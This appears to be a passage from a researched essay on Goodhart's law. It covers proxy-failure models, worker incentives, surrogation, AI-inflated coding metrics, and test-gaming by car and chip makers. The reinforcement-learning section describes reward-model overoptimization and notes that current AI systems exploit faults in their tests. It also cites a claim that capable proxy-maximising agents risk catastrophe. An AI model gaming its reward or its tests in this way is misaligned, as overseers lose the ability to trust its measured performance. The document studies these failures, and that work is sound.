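where μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation for right answers, and μ₂ and σ₂ those for wrong ones. Suppose the means differ by 1 and right answers have a standard deviation of 1. If wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.25, the turning point is around 3,000 answers. If it is 1.5, the turning point is around 7. So a team would need to know the spread of its errors quite precisely to use this formula, and normal errors are no guarantee of safety.

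Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, classify the outcomes by what happens to the goal as selection on M becomes ever stricter:

| Case | What happens to the goal | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | It goes to its maximum, and M stays correlated with it among the selected candidates | A heavy-tailed goal with thin-tailed errors |
| Benign | It goes to its maximum, although that correlation fades to zero | A normal goal with smaller normal errors |
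| Weak | It stays below some level short of its maximum | A bounded goal with independent exponential or power-law errors |
| Strong | It falls to its minimum | Heavy-tailed errors that are largest where the goal is lowest |

El-Mhamdi used "weak" and "strong" differently in the 2024 paper, where "strong" meant any negative correlation between M and G among the top candidates. A case where the goal rises and then falls back to its average therefore counts as strong under the 2024 definition but weak under the 2025 one.

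The strong case in the table comes from an example that Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed, in which poor candidates get the biggest errors. Oddly, the goal falls faster in that example when the errors have a lighter tail, so we need to know which candidates the errors affect as well as how the errors are distributed.

A simulation in the 2024 paper suggests how such a link between goal and error could arise. A program recommends content to a user whose taste gradually shifts towards whatever the program has already recommended. The measure is an estimate of the user's satisfaction, and its only error is that it understates how quickly the taste shifts. Across 100,000 versions of the program, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The version that scored highest on the measure, with 61,099, scored only 986 on the goal, where the best available version would have scored 56,539. The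 toy model shows that one wrong number in a feedback loop can make the top-scoring version a very poor choice even when the overall correlation is fairly high, though El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard it as compelling evidence about real systems.

### When the measure leaves something out

A subset proxy, which ignores part of the goal, can do harm even with no random error. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell published a model of such proxies in 2020, and Neth restates and criticises it. In the model, the world has several features, and more of each is better. A budget limits how much people can have of all the features combined, and each feature has a minimum level.

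Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that maximising a proxy reduces every feature it omits to its lowest possible value. If an omitted feature were above that value, someone could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a measured feature. That would raise the proxy, so it could not have been at its maximum.

Neth illustrates the model with two features, x and y, whose total value is x + y. The budget is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and both floors are zero. Neth calls the features happiness and beauty, but they could equally be the efficiency and durability of a pump. The best affordable design has both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. Now suppose the designers start at (3, 3) and try to raise x alone:

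| x | y | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

At first they use up spare budget, which makes the pump more efficient without making it less durable. After that, each gain in efficiency is outweighed by the loss of durability. By the end, the pump is 42 per cent more efficient than at the start but considerably worse overall.

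If they start at (2, 2) instead, the total is 4. Pushing x to its maximum brings them to the same final design, worth 4.25, so following the proxy leaves them better off than doing nothing, though stopping at (4, 2) would have been better still.

Neth uses the second starting point to criticise compactness, the condition under which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expected harm. Roughly, it requires that nobody can keep changing the features indefinitely without either running out of budget or falling below a given total value, even if the floors are ignored. The example meets this condition from either starting point, yet the proxy does harm from only one of them. The theorem establishes only that value would fall below any chosen level if some omitted feature had a low enough floor. The condition is also too strict, because it excludes every case in which there is a limit to how bad things can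 get, and proxies can fail in those cases too.

Neth proposes two conditions instead:

- *Minimal Balance* holds if every best affordable state keeps at least one omitted feature above its floor. Maximising the proxy then can't lead to the best state.
- *Actual Balance* holds if some omitted feature is above its floor today, and every affordable state with that feature at its floor is worse than today. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than they started.

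Actual Balance holds at (3, 3), where the total is 6 and no design with y = 0 is worth more than 4.25. It fails at (2, 2). To check whether Actual Balance holds, people only need to say which of two states is better, without putting a number on either.

The floors suggest a practical remedy, which is to set minimums for the features the proxy omits. If the customer's contract required y to be at least 2, designers who cared only about x would stop at (4, 2), and the total would be no lower than the 6 they started with. This works only for features that someone can measure well enough to enforce a minimum, and features are often left out of a proxy because they are hard to measure.

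Neth's results concern the long run and do not show how soon the harm arrives. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) has a similar pair of results for AI agents. A sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy will bring about a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. But however little information there is, maximising some proxy will improve on the present if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. The paper calls this "Goldilocks' law", but does not determine where the right limit lies in any real case.

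### What happened when researchers pushed a proxy

AI researchers can vary the pressure on a proxy over a very wide range and record the goal at every step, which is hard to do with pumps or people. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) did this at the AI company OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Companies often train a language model with a reward model, a second program that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Human judgments were too expensive to collect in the number needed, so the researchers replaced the human with one large reward model and used its "gold" score as G. They then trained smaller reward models on comparisons labelled by the large one and used the smaller models' scores as M.

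The simplest way to apply pressure was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. They expressed the amount of pressure as a Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), a quantity that describes how far the selected answers differ from the model's usual ones. For best-of-n it has an exact formula, in units called nats:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

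That gives 3.6 nats for the best of 100 answers, 5.9 for the best of 1,000 and 10 for the best of 60,000. Because this value grows logarithmically with n, best-of-n applies mild pressure even when n is large.

The proxy score kept rising as they increased n, but the gold score rose and then fell. With d = √KL, the gold score closely followed

gold score = d(α − βd).

Here α describes how quickly selection helps at first, and β how quickly the benefit wears off. The curve peaks at d = α/2β, where the gold score is α²/4β. Halving β would therefore double the peak score and quadruple the KL at which it occurs. Reinforcement learning, which retrains the model to score well, gave a similar curve with the formula d(α − β ln d).

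Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies and proxies trained on more comparisons did better, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Using a larger language model to write the answers barely changed where the peak came.

Random error alone, as in the pump example, could not have made the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal failure. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training examples, a reward model may learn to prefer length without limit. The researchers did not expect adversarial failure, because their models were too weak for it, and they warned that the curves might not hold for stronger ones. Current AI systems do exploit faults in their tests (see the section on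 benchmarks).

The smooth curves are averages over many questions, and a single question would not have shown where the peak is. On the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a description of a tornado, with a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole and had the highest gold score, 0.55.

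OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that, on tasks such as summarising text, reinforcement learning could usually reach around 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. This figure is historical and specific to particular models and tasks, so another team shouldn't adopt it as a limit.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) later repeated the experiment with a much larger gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, to test how the limit depends on the data behind the proxy. The best attainable gain grew roughly as √min(ln C, KL), where C is the number of comparisons. Extra pressure therefore stops helping once KL exceeds about ln C. Extra data helps very slowly, since squaring C raises the best attainable gain by only about 40 per cent. The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to C or √C, but they are less decisive between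 √ln C and ln C, which fitted almost equally well for the smallest proxies (0.992 and 0.990, where 1 is a perfect fit).

How far a measure can be pushed also depends on the optimisation method. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that best-of-n avoids the worst failures that reinforcement learning can suffer even with a KL penalty, provided the tails are no heavier than a stated limit.

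Outright failures may also be less common than the 2022 curves suggest, at least under mild pressure. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task with checkable answers, using each model to pick the best of up to 32 answers. The top-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average in only six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all of which involved writing computer code. With one reward model, accuracy was highest when it chose between 2 answers and had fallen by about 6 percentage points when it chose among 32. Three others reduced accuracy as soon as they were used to choose, with losses of between 8 and 17 points.

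### What a team can estimate in advance

The most useful preparation is to record both M and G for a sample of candidates before M becomes a target. The team can use this sample to estimate the variance of the discrepancy, calculate how much of a winning score to believe, and check whether the errors are larger among poor candidates. Gui and colleagues recommend plotting, on a logarithmic scale, the share of poor candidates that score above each level. A line that bends downwards means a thin tail, a straight line means exponential errors, and a line that flattens out is a warning of heavy tails.

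The highest-scoring candidates should be checked separately because most selected candidates come from near the top. When someone picks the best of 64, about half of the winners come from the top 1 per cent of candidates. Gui and colleagues compare the average goal value among the highest-scoring candidates with the average for all candidates. Where the top group is worse, they use half of the data to choose a limit on n, the number of candidates to pick from, and the other half to test it. Compared with always picking the best of 32, this raised accuracy by about 9 percentage points in the six bad combinations and by less than 1 point over all 65. Ordinary ranking accuracy predicted the problem about as well as their new statistic did, so a team without the new statistic can still use ranking accuracy as a warning.

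For each thing the measure omits, the team can ask Neth's question: if it fell to the lowest level the rules and budget allow, could anything the measure counts make up for the loss? People who know the work can often answer without data.

Gui and colleagues prove that no finite set of candidates can rule out a fall in the goal when selecting from a larger set. In one of their simulations the goal was still rising at n = 512, although their theory guarantees that it eventually falls. Rare faults cause the same problem on a test rig. Suppose one pump in 1,000 has a wiring fault that produces an enormous efficiency reading. A team that carefully checks 300 pumps has a 74 per cent chance of seeing no such fault. If it then picks the pump with the highest reading out of 10,000, it will almost certainly pick a faulty one.

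Records from before the target also can't show what people will do once the target exists, which depends partly on how easily they can manipulate the measure. A cautious team will push the measure no harder than it has been pushed while someone also recorded how well the goal was met, and will check the goal again before going further.

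## Deciding how much reward to attach to a measure

A bigger bonus puts more pressure on a measure. It can do damage even when nobody cheats, so hiring inspectors to catch cheats isn't enough. People have limited time and attention, and what they give to the rewarded part of a job is often taken from the rest.

### A worker with two tasks

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) sets out the standard economic model of this problem. Suppose an assembler builds pumps and checks their seals. The firm can count the pumps but has no record of how carefully she checks. On a fixed wage, she puts 10 units of effort into each task. Unlike most earlier theorists, Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do some work without extra pay, and may enjoy it. An extra unit of effort on building is worth £6 to the firm.

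Now the firm adds a piece rate of *a* pounds for each unit of effort on building, which it works out from the count. Let u be the effort she adds to building and v the effort she adds to checking, which may be negative. Suppose that departing from her usual routine costs her, in pounds,

½u² + ½v² + ½uv.

Because of the last term, the harder she works at one task, the more tiring each extra unit of the other becomes. She maximises au minus this cost by choosing u = 4a/3 and v = −2a/3, so she takes one unit of effort away from checking for every two she adds to building. The joint gain to firm and worker is the value of these changes minus their cost to her. The piece-rate payment cancels out, because the firm pays what she receives.

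| Piece rate | Effort on building | Effort on checking | Joint gain if a unit of checking is worth £0 | If it is worth £6 | If it is worth £12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | 10 | 10 | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| £3 | 14 | 8 | £18 | £6 | −£6 |
| £6 | 18 | 6 | £24 | £0 | −£24 |

If the seals don't matter, the best piece rate is £6, the full value of her building work. If checking is worth as much as building, the best rate falls to £3. If it is worth twice as much, any piece rate does harm, even though the firm's pump count would rise by as much as 80 per cent.

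Holmstrom and Milgrom's general formula for the best rate is

a = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)].

B₁ and B₂ are the values of an extra unit of effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how quickly each task becomes tiring, and C₁₂ describes how much more tiring each task becomes with effort on the other. In the example, C₁₁ and C₂₂ are 1 and C₁₂ is ½. The worker's dislike of risk is r, and σ² is the variance of the measurement error. A noisy measure makes part of her pay random, which she dislikes, so the best rate falls as the noise grows. The table omits this effect by setting r = 0, which means that she doesn't mind risk.

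The formula can also give a negative rate, which would mean fining her for every pump. She could avoid the fine by hiding finished pumps, so in practice the best rate would be zero. If the tasks help each other, C₁₂ is negative and the best rate goes up. That might happen if building pumps taught her where seals tend to leak.

One of Holmstrom and Milgrom's results is more extreme. Suppose a builder is remodelling a house, an hour spent on finishing punctually is exactly as tiring as an hour spent on detail, and the job is worthless without some attention to detail. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, then draws all the builder's effort to punctuality, so the best contract is a fixed fee even if the builder is indifferent to risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom think this is why contracts for home remodelling rarely reward timely completion, while commercial construction contracts, whose buyers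 can specify and check quality, often do. They also suggest a more mundane explanation: homeowners keep changing the design, which would void the deadline.

The case for paying a fixed wage depends on what people do without a bonus. It fails if the assembler would do no work on a fixed wage.

Under the model, dividing the work differently may also help. One assembler could build pumps on a high piece rate while a second checked seals for a wage, so neither would have a bonus to gain by neglecting the seals. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that, under some extra assumptions, an employer should make two jobs differ as much as possible in how easy they are to measure, even if the two workers are identical.

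### Paying for quantity in Chinese factories

The model predicts that a bonus for quantity will lower quality where nobody can trace bad work to the person who did it. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, with 126 workers who packed or assembled clocks, alarms and GPS devices at five factories in Fujian between 2009 and 2012. Their employers counted each person's output but inspected at most 5 per cent of the goods, without recording who had made them. The researchers hired inspectors who secretly checked every item and knew who had made it.

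After a baseline period, half the workers received a letter offering a bonus for every unit they produced above an hourly target. The target was on average 24 per cent above normal output. The other half received a letter that only encouraged them to work hard, and the two groups then swapped. In one session the average bonus was 25 yuan, on top of daily pay of about 60 to 65 yuan.

| Change | All workers | Workers normally on a flat wage | Workers normally on a piece rate |
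|---|---|---|---|
| Output, encouraging letter compared with baseline | +9% | +21% | +1% (not significant) |
| Output, bonus compared with letter | +16% | +29% | +4% |
| Defect rate, bonus compared with letter | +72% | +97% | No significant change |

Defects rose from a low base, averaging 9 for every 1,000 opportunities to make a mistake in the baseline period, 12 with the letter and 16 with the bonus. The researchers found that output minus defects still rose. Whether the bonus was worth paying depends on the cost of a defect, which is presumably small for a badly packed wall clock and larger for a burglar alarm that doesn't go off.

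The effect of the encouraging letter may be the most useful finding for a manager. The letter raised output among flat-wage workers by about a fifth, and comparing each worker with their own baseline showed no significant increase in defects from the letter alone. So these people could work faster without lowering quality, but the bonus gave them a reason to let quality fall as they sped up.

The comparison between flat-wage and piece-rate workers is less secure because the factories had chosen the form of pay and the tasks differed. Hong and colleagues suspect that the piece-rate workers were already close to their limit. Each bonus also lasted only about a day, so the experiment can't show what a permanent one would do.

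Earlier studies had found weak evidence of a trade-off or none. Hong and colleagues point out that in most of them the employer could observe the unrewarded work. When two of the same researchers paid a quantity bonus in one of these factories for tasks where managers could see the quality, quality did not fall. Referees for an economics journal behaved similarly when the journal paid them to report on time. Their recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, were as good as before, but their anonymous reports to authors became slightly shorter.

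Some people also seem to respond less to the money. *Performance pay and multitasking in mission-oriented jobs* (Jones, Tonin and Vlassopoulos, 2018) reports a laboratory experiment in which paying for one dimension of work reduced effort on the other, except when the work served a mission, in which case payment changed little on either dimension. In trials in Kenya and India that Hong and colleagues cite, performance pay for teachers raised the rewarded results without harming the other results that the researchers measured. That counts against the model's best-known application, although curiosity and creative thinking, which critics of such pay worry about most, are hard to measure in any trial.

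### Surrogation

The assembler in the model knows that the seals matter but neglects them for money. People can also neglect part of a goal because they have come to treat the measure as the goal itself, which is called surrogation. UNSW Business School's *How organisations can tackle unconscious bias in decision-making* gives the example of someone who treats a step count as the sole measure of well-being and overlooks nutrition, posture and mental health.

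*Lost in Translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012) named surrogation and studied how pay affects it in managers. In two experiments, surrogation was more common among managers whose pay depended on a single measure of a strategic aim than among those whose pay depended on several measures of the same aim. When several measures sometimes give conflicting results, it is presumably harder to mistake any one of them for the aim.

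In *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013), the same researchers then asked whether involving managers in the strategy would reduce surrogation. Managers who chose the strategy surrogated less. To their surprise, the researchers found no such benefit when managers deliberated about the strategy without choosing it. Consulting staff about the options while somebody else decides may therefore do little to keep the purpose in their minds.

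Removing the pay doesn't fully remove the problem. The talk *Surrogation* reports an experiment in which the presence of a measure made managers surrogate even with no money attached. It also reports support for the theory that surrogating takes less mental effort than keeping the measure and the aim apart. A brain-imaging experiment, *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives*, fits that theory. Phrases about measures produced brain activity like that for concrete words, while phrases about strategy produced activity like that for abstract words. People with more brain activity and longer response times surrogated less, but this correlation is only weak evidence that making managers think for longer would help.

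Flexible measurement systems may also help. In *Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (2023), Linda Chang, Mandy Cheng and Kelly Wang studied managers' decisions about product innovation. They found that flexible measures reduced surrogation when the business environment was changing quickly and when choosing one investment meant giving up another.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a related change in what people want, which he calls value capture. Someone whose values are rich, subtle or still forming enters an institution or uses a technology that offers a simplified version of those values, usually a number. They then begin to reason from the simplified version instead. Nguyen's examples include fitness trackers, social media "likes" and academics' citation counts. He objects that the person has let an institution decide what matters, using a number it designed to suit its own needs and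 to be the same for everyone.

Surrogation is a mistake about what a number stands for, and a reminder may correct it. A person affected by value capture may know that steps are not health and still care more about the steps. In the pump example, value capture would change how much effort the assembler puts into each task on a fixed wage, so abolishing the piece rate might not bring back the careful checking. Nguyen argues from recognisable cases and does not estimate how often value capture happens or how long it lasts.

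### Setting weights when people can alter the inputs

Many programmes reward a score that combines several inputs, and then they have to decide how much each should count. The usual method is to choose the weights that best predicted the goal in past records. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart’s Law and Machine Learning*, worked out what goes wrong when people learn the weights and can alter the inputs at a known cost. (This is the same Charles Goodhart.)

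Suppose old records show that suppliers who file more test reports deliver better pumps, so a buyer gives each supplier b points per report. Suppliers can also file pointless reports, but the effort of filing d of them is equivalent to losing d²/2 points. A supplier therefore does best by filing b pointless reports, which raises its score by b². At 2 points per report, each supplier files two pointless reports and raises its score by 4 points. At 1 point per report, each files one and raises its score by 1 point, so halving the reward cuts the inflation to a quarter.

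With several inputs, the inflation is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Ridge regression penalises that sum, and statisticians usually use it to stop a formula from fitting noise. Hennessy and Goodhart show that manipulation is another reason to use it.

In this example the buyer could deduct 4 points from everyone. The ranking would be the same as before, but every supplier would have wasted effort on reports that helped nobody. Hennessy and Goodhart argue that a statistician who ignores this wasted effort will choose weights that are bad for society.

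Deducting a constant no longer works if how hard it is to inflate an input depends on the *percentage* change. A supplier with 100 genuine reports can then add ten as easily as a supplier with ten can add one, so the inflation is largest where the input is already high, and the buyer has to reduce the weight itself. Hennessy and Goodhart prove that one procedure withstands manipulation in both this case and the previous one. The buyer works out how people would respond to each possible set of weights, changes the old records to match, and keeps the weights that predict best on the changed records.

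The procedure requires the buyer to know how much money or effort manipulation takes, and few buyers will. A formula that is vulnerable to manipulation will still pass cross-validation, the standard practice of testing it on records held back from the fitting, because nobody had a reason to manipulate those records.

### Software output as a current case

Managers have long wanted to measure programmers' output, and AI tools that write code have made the usual measures much easier to raise. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year. The measure was the number of merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a batch of proposed changes to a program, and merging adds it to the product.

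The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. Developers wrote an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, the tenth month after the company announced the target. Output barely changed at the announcement. A developer's output rose by about 12 per cent when they began using AI and continued to rise with use. The researchers attribute an increase of roughly 50 per cent to each developer's own use of AI. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once, and the researchers can't tell from the data how much of it was due to AI.

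The obvious way to game this target is to split one change into several, which would make pull requests smaller. He and colleagues found that the median pull request instead grew from 35 lines to 61. New features and bug fixes increased faster than pull requests as a whole, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. These are good checks, although size is weaker evidence than it used to be because AI can produce extra lines with very little effort.

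The unmeasured task was review. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The company did not have to undo a larger share of changes than before, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality but does little to rule out slower harm, such as code becoming hard to maintain.

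This looks like the pump assembler neglecting the seals, but the study can't show that the target was responsible. He and colleagues had no comparison company that bought the same tools without setting a target, and reviewers at such a company might have been just as overwhelmed.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, compared several measures of output. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each AI user with a similar developer from a year earlier. Their estimates are for developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone:

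| Measure | Level after adoption (1 = no change) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A manager could therefore report a gain of 30 per cent or of more than 1,600 per cent from the same developers. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps had generally grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any marketplace. They think human work such as review limits how much of the extra code reaches users, though they can't tell whether use of new apps did not rise because the apps were poor or because customers were slow to find them.

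*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found a similar gap across about 700 firms. AI agents increased lines of code by 30 per cent and pull requests by 23 per cent, but there was no significant increase in completed tasks or projects, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12 per cent. Reviews took longer, and more of the changes needed revision.

These two studies show that counts of coding activity had become poor guides to finished software even where nobody was rewarded for them. Neither study is about people chasing a target, so they are not evidence of target substitution. Releases look like a better measure, but these data don't show whether that would still be true if companies paid teams for releases, since a team can split a release as easily as a pull request.

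Some companies reward the use of AI itself, which is even further from the goal. He and colleagues cite Shopify, which made effective use of AI "a fundamental expectation" of every employee, and Coinbase, which dismissed engineers who did not adopt the tools. Other companies rank staff on leaderboards by their use of tokens, the fragments of text by which AI companies measure and bill usage. The opinion piece *AI success depends on business outcomes, not usage vanity metrics* (Finlayson, 2026) argues that these leaderboards measure the wrong thing.

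The company that He and colleagues studied shows how such a ranking could mislead. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on its main AI tool rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose by a factor of about 1.7. The heaviest users did gain the most output, but productive developers may simply find more uses for AI. This correlation therefore doesn't justify rewarding usage, just as the correlation between irregular heartbeats and death didn't justify prescribing drugs to suppress the irregular beats.

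### Choosing the form of the reward

Attaching no reward makes most sense when the unmeasured part of the work is valuable, nobody can observe it, and people will do a decent job without a bonus. The drawback is losing the extra effort a bonus would have produced, which was considerable among the flat-wage workers in Fujian. An encouraging letter may recover some of that effort. Some surrogation is still likely if managers keep publishing the number.

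Using several measures reduces surrogation and can reveal neglected work. Hong and colleagues advise employers who can't pay for every dimension of a job to at least observe the unrewarded ones, and perhaps publish the results. Spreading the weight also reduces manipulation. If the pump buyer replaced one input weighted 2 with two inputs weighted 1 each, both equally hard to manipulate, the inflation would fall from 4 points to 2. But somebody has to choose the weights, and several measures offer little protection if they all omit the same thing. A software company that rewarded commits, pull requests and lines of code would still pay nothing for review.

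A threshold reward is a fixed sum for anyone who reaches a set level. It suits goals that people can have enough of, such as warmth, because nobody gains by pushing the reading from 21 degrees to 25. But near the threshold, a tiny difference decides whether someone gets the whole bonus. In the laboratory experiment reported in *Are You Paying Your Employees to Cheat?*, participants made words from anagrams and reported their own scores. Target-based pay led to significantly more false claims than a piece rate or a tournament, and participants found about as many real words under all three.

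A sliding scale has no threshold, because it pays a little more for each improvement. Earlier work by Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that, under certain conditions, the best contract adds the same amount of pay for each equal improvement, which keeps the worker's effort steady however well or badly the period has gone so far. With a threshold, someone who has already passed it, or has no hope of reaching it, can stop trying. But a sliding scale also keeps rewarding increases in the measure after they stop serving the goal. A programme can cap the payment at the highest level of the measure at which someone has also checked the goal. People who reach the cap will have no financial reason to go further, which is a loss if the measure was still sound at that point.

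## Testing products whose makers know the test

Makers usually know the test procedure in advance. There are good reasons to tell them, since they can't design for a requirement they haven't seen, and a published procedure lets rivals and customers repeat the result. But designers can then rely on whatever conditions the test keeps constant. An American crash test, a computer benchmark and the Volkswagen emissions scandal show how this changes products. The makers' conduct in these cases ranges from a reasonable design choice to a crime.

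### Cars that were stronger on one side

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit body funded by American car insurers, rates cars by crashing them. In 2012 it introduced a "small overlap" test, in which a car hits a barrier at 40 miles an hour with only the driver's-side quarter of its width. This imitates clipping a tree, a pole or the corner of another car. The impact misses most of the structure that absorbs a head-on crash, and at first most models did badly. By mid-2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, according to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016). Nearly three-quarters of those vehicles then earned the top rating, "good".

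The institute took seven small SUVs that had good driver-side ratings and crashed them on the passenger's side. Only one would have earned a good rating there. The table also compares intrusion, which is how far a crash pushes parts of the car into the space where people sit.

| Model | Passenger-side result | Did both sides look alike? | Intrusion compared with the driver's side |
|---|---|---|---|
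| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Yes | Similar |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Acceptable | Yes | Virtually identical |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Acceptable | Yes | Slightly more |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Acceptable | Yes | Substantially more |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Marginal | Yes | Substantially more |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Marginal | No | 10 inches more |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Poor | No | 13 inches more |

The RAV4's door came open, and the Rogue's door-hinge pillar tore off completely.

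The makers had not broken any rules. The institute tested the driver's side because every car has a driver. Its chief research officer, David Zuby, said it had encouraged makers to start there if that meant improving more vehicles quickly. In a real crash, though, either front corner may hit a tree. More than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in frontal crashes in the United States in 2014.

Engineers could not have found the problem by looking, because the Forester and the CX-5 appeared symmetrical with their bumper covers off. IIHS thinks their makers probably used stronger or slightly thicker material on the driver's side only. Some of the difference between sides is unrelated to the test, because the structures that hold the steering wheel and pedals also brace the driver's side. The Encore lost its good rating only because a dummy's head slid between the two front airbags.

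The best evidence that the choice of side mattered comes from a spot check on two of the cars. The institute also struck the RAV4 and the CR-V on the passenger's side in its older "moderate overlap" test, which uses 40 per cent of the car's width. Both would have earned a good rating, with little difference from the driver's side. Becky Mueller, who led the study, pointed out that makers sell many of these models in countries where the driver sits on the right, and that testers there run the moderate test on that side. Only IIHS ran the small overlap test, and it had previously struck only the driver's side. The RAV4 failed that test on the passenger's side, though it held up on both sides in the moderate test. Two cars are a small sample, but the bracing around the pedals can't easily explain this pattern.

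In 2017 the institute added a passenger-side test and made a good or acceptable result a condition of its highest award for 2018. Of the first 13 midsize cars tested, ten earned a good rating, one was acceptable and two were marginal, according to IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017). None was rated marginal or poor for structure. These cars were newer and of a different type than those in the 2016 study, so this isn't a clean before-and-after comparison. Still, Mueller thought some makers had responded to that study, since many of the cars had improved passenger airbags that seemed designed for the new test.

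The two sides were still not equally strong. In the Mazda 6, which earned a good rating overall, intrusion reached 9 inches on the passenger's side and 5 on the driver's. Subaru's Outback also earned a good rating, but the Forester's marginal rating still applied to the 2018 model.

### A compiler tuned to one benchmark

The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) is a non-profit consortium that publishes benchmarks for comparing computers. Its processor suites are collections of real programs, and a machine's score depends on how quickly it runs them. SPEC distributes the programs as source code, the text that programmers write. Each tester translates this code into machine instructions with a compiler, a program that may rearrange the work as long as the answers stay correct. A better compiler therefore raises the score on the same hardware.

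In February 2024 SPEC began attaching a note to results that computer makers had obtained with certain versions of Intel's compiler. In the note on one result, for a server made by xFusion, SPEC wrote that the compiler used "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset" to speed up a program called xalancbmk. SPEC ruled that the technique had "narrow applicability" and said it would publish no more results that used it. It attached the note to more than 2,600 results, mostly for one generation of Intel's server chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks*.

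Xalancbmk converts structured documents into web pages. Every tester has the same code and, as SPEC's *523.xalancbmk_r* explains, gives it a document and a stylesheet to process. In ordinary use, people run such programs on documents that vary widely in size and structure. A compiler writer who has the test document can find which parts of the program take the most time on it and arrange the instructions or data to make those parts faster. The program still converts other documents correctly, but perhaps no faster than before. SPEC has not published exactly what Intel's compiler did.

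Measurements on much smaller programs show how much a known input can help. *Automatically Tuning the GCC Compiler to Optimize the Performance of Applications* (2017) describes a search for the best compiler settings for a set of benchmarks for embedded systems, the small computers inside other devices. The benchmarks' input data was written into their code, where the compiler could use it. In one mathematical program, the best settings cut the running time by 18 per cent. After the researchers hid the input from the compiler, the best settings cut it by 8 per cent. Nobody had intended to cheat, and the researchers noticed the fault only while looking for faster settings.

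The hardware site Phoronix estimated that Intel's optimisation could raise the overall integer score by 9 per cent in the speed test, which times one task, and by about 4 per cent in the rate test, which runs many copies at once. Club386's *Intel is accused of cheating its CPU performance but not by AMD* reports both figures. The gains are small because each overall score is the geometric mean of ten programs' scores, so making xalancbmk alone f times as fast multiplies the overall score by f^(1/10). An overall gain of 4 per cent requires xalancbmk to run about 1.5 times as fast (1.04¹⁰ = 1.48), and 9 per cent requires about 2.4 times.

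ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* shows the gap by comparing two servers. One had an older Intel chip and the disputed compiler. The other had a newer chip with nearly the same design, a higher clock speed and a compiler without the optimisation. The newer machine was faster on nine of the ten programs but markedly slower on xalancbmk. The comparison doesn't show how SPEC discovered the problem. ServeTheHome noted that Intel had already removed the optimisation by the time the notes appeared, and suspected that the matter had been settled privately some time before.

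### Where permitted tuning ends

The rules for that suite, which SPEC (2020) last revised before the ruling, required any technique to improve performance for "a class of programs larger than" the suites. SPEC also admitted that it is sometimes hard to draw an exact line between a legitimate optimisation that happens to help a benchmark and one that helps only the benchmark.

The rules for the suites that SPEC released in May 2026 go into much more detail. They ban "benchmark specials", techniques so narrowly tuned to a SPEC program that they would not reasonably apply to independently written software in real use. Under SPEC's current rules, the committee asks two factual questions:

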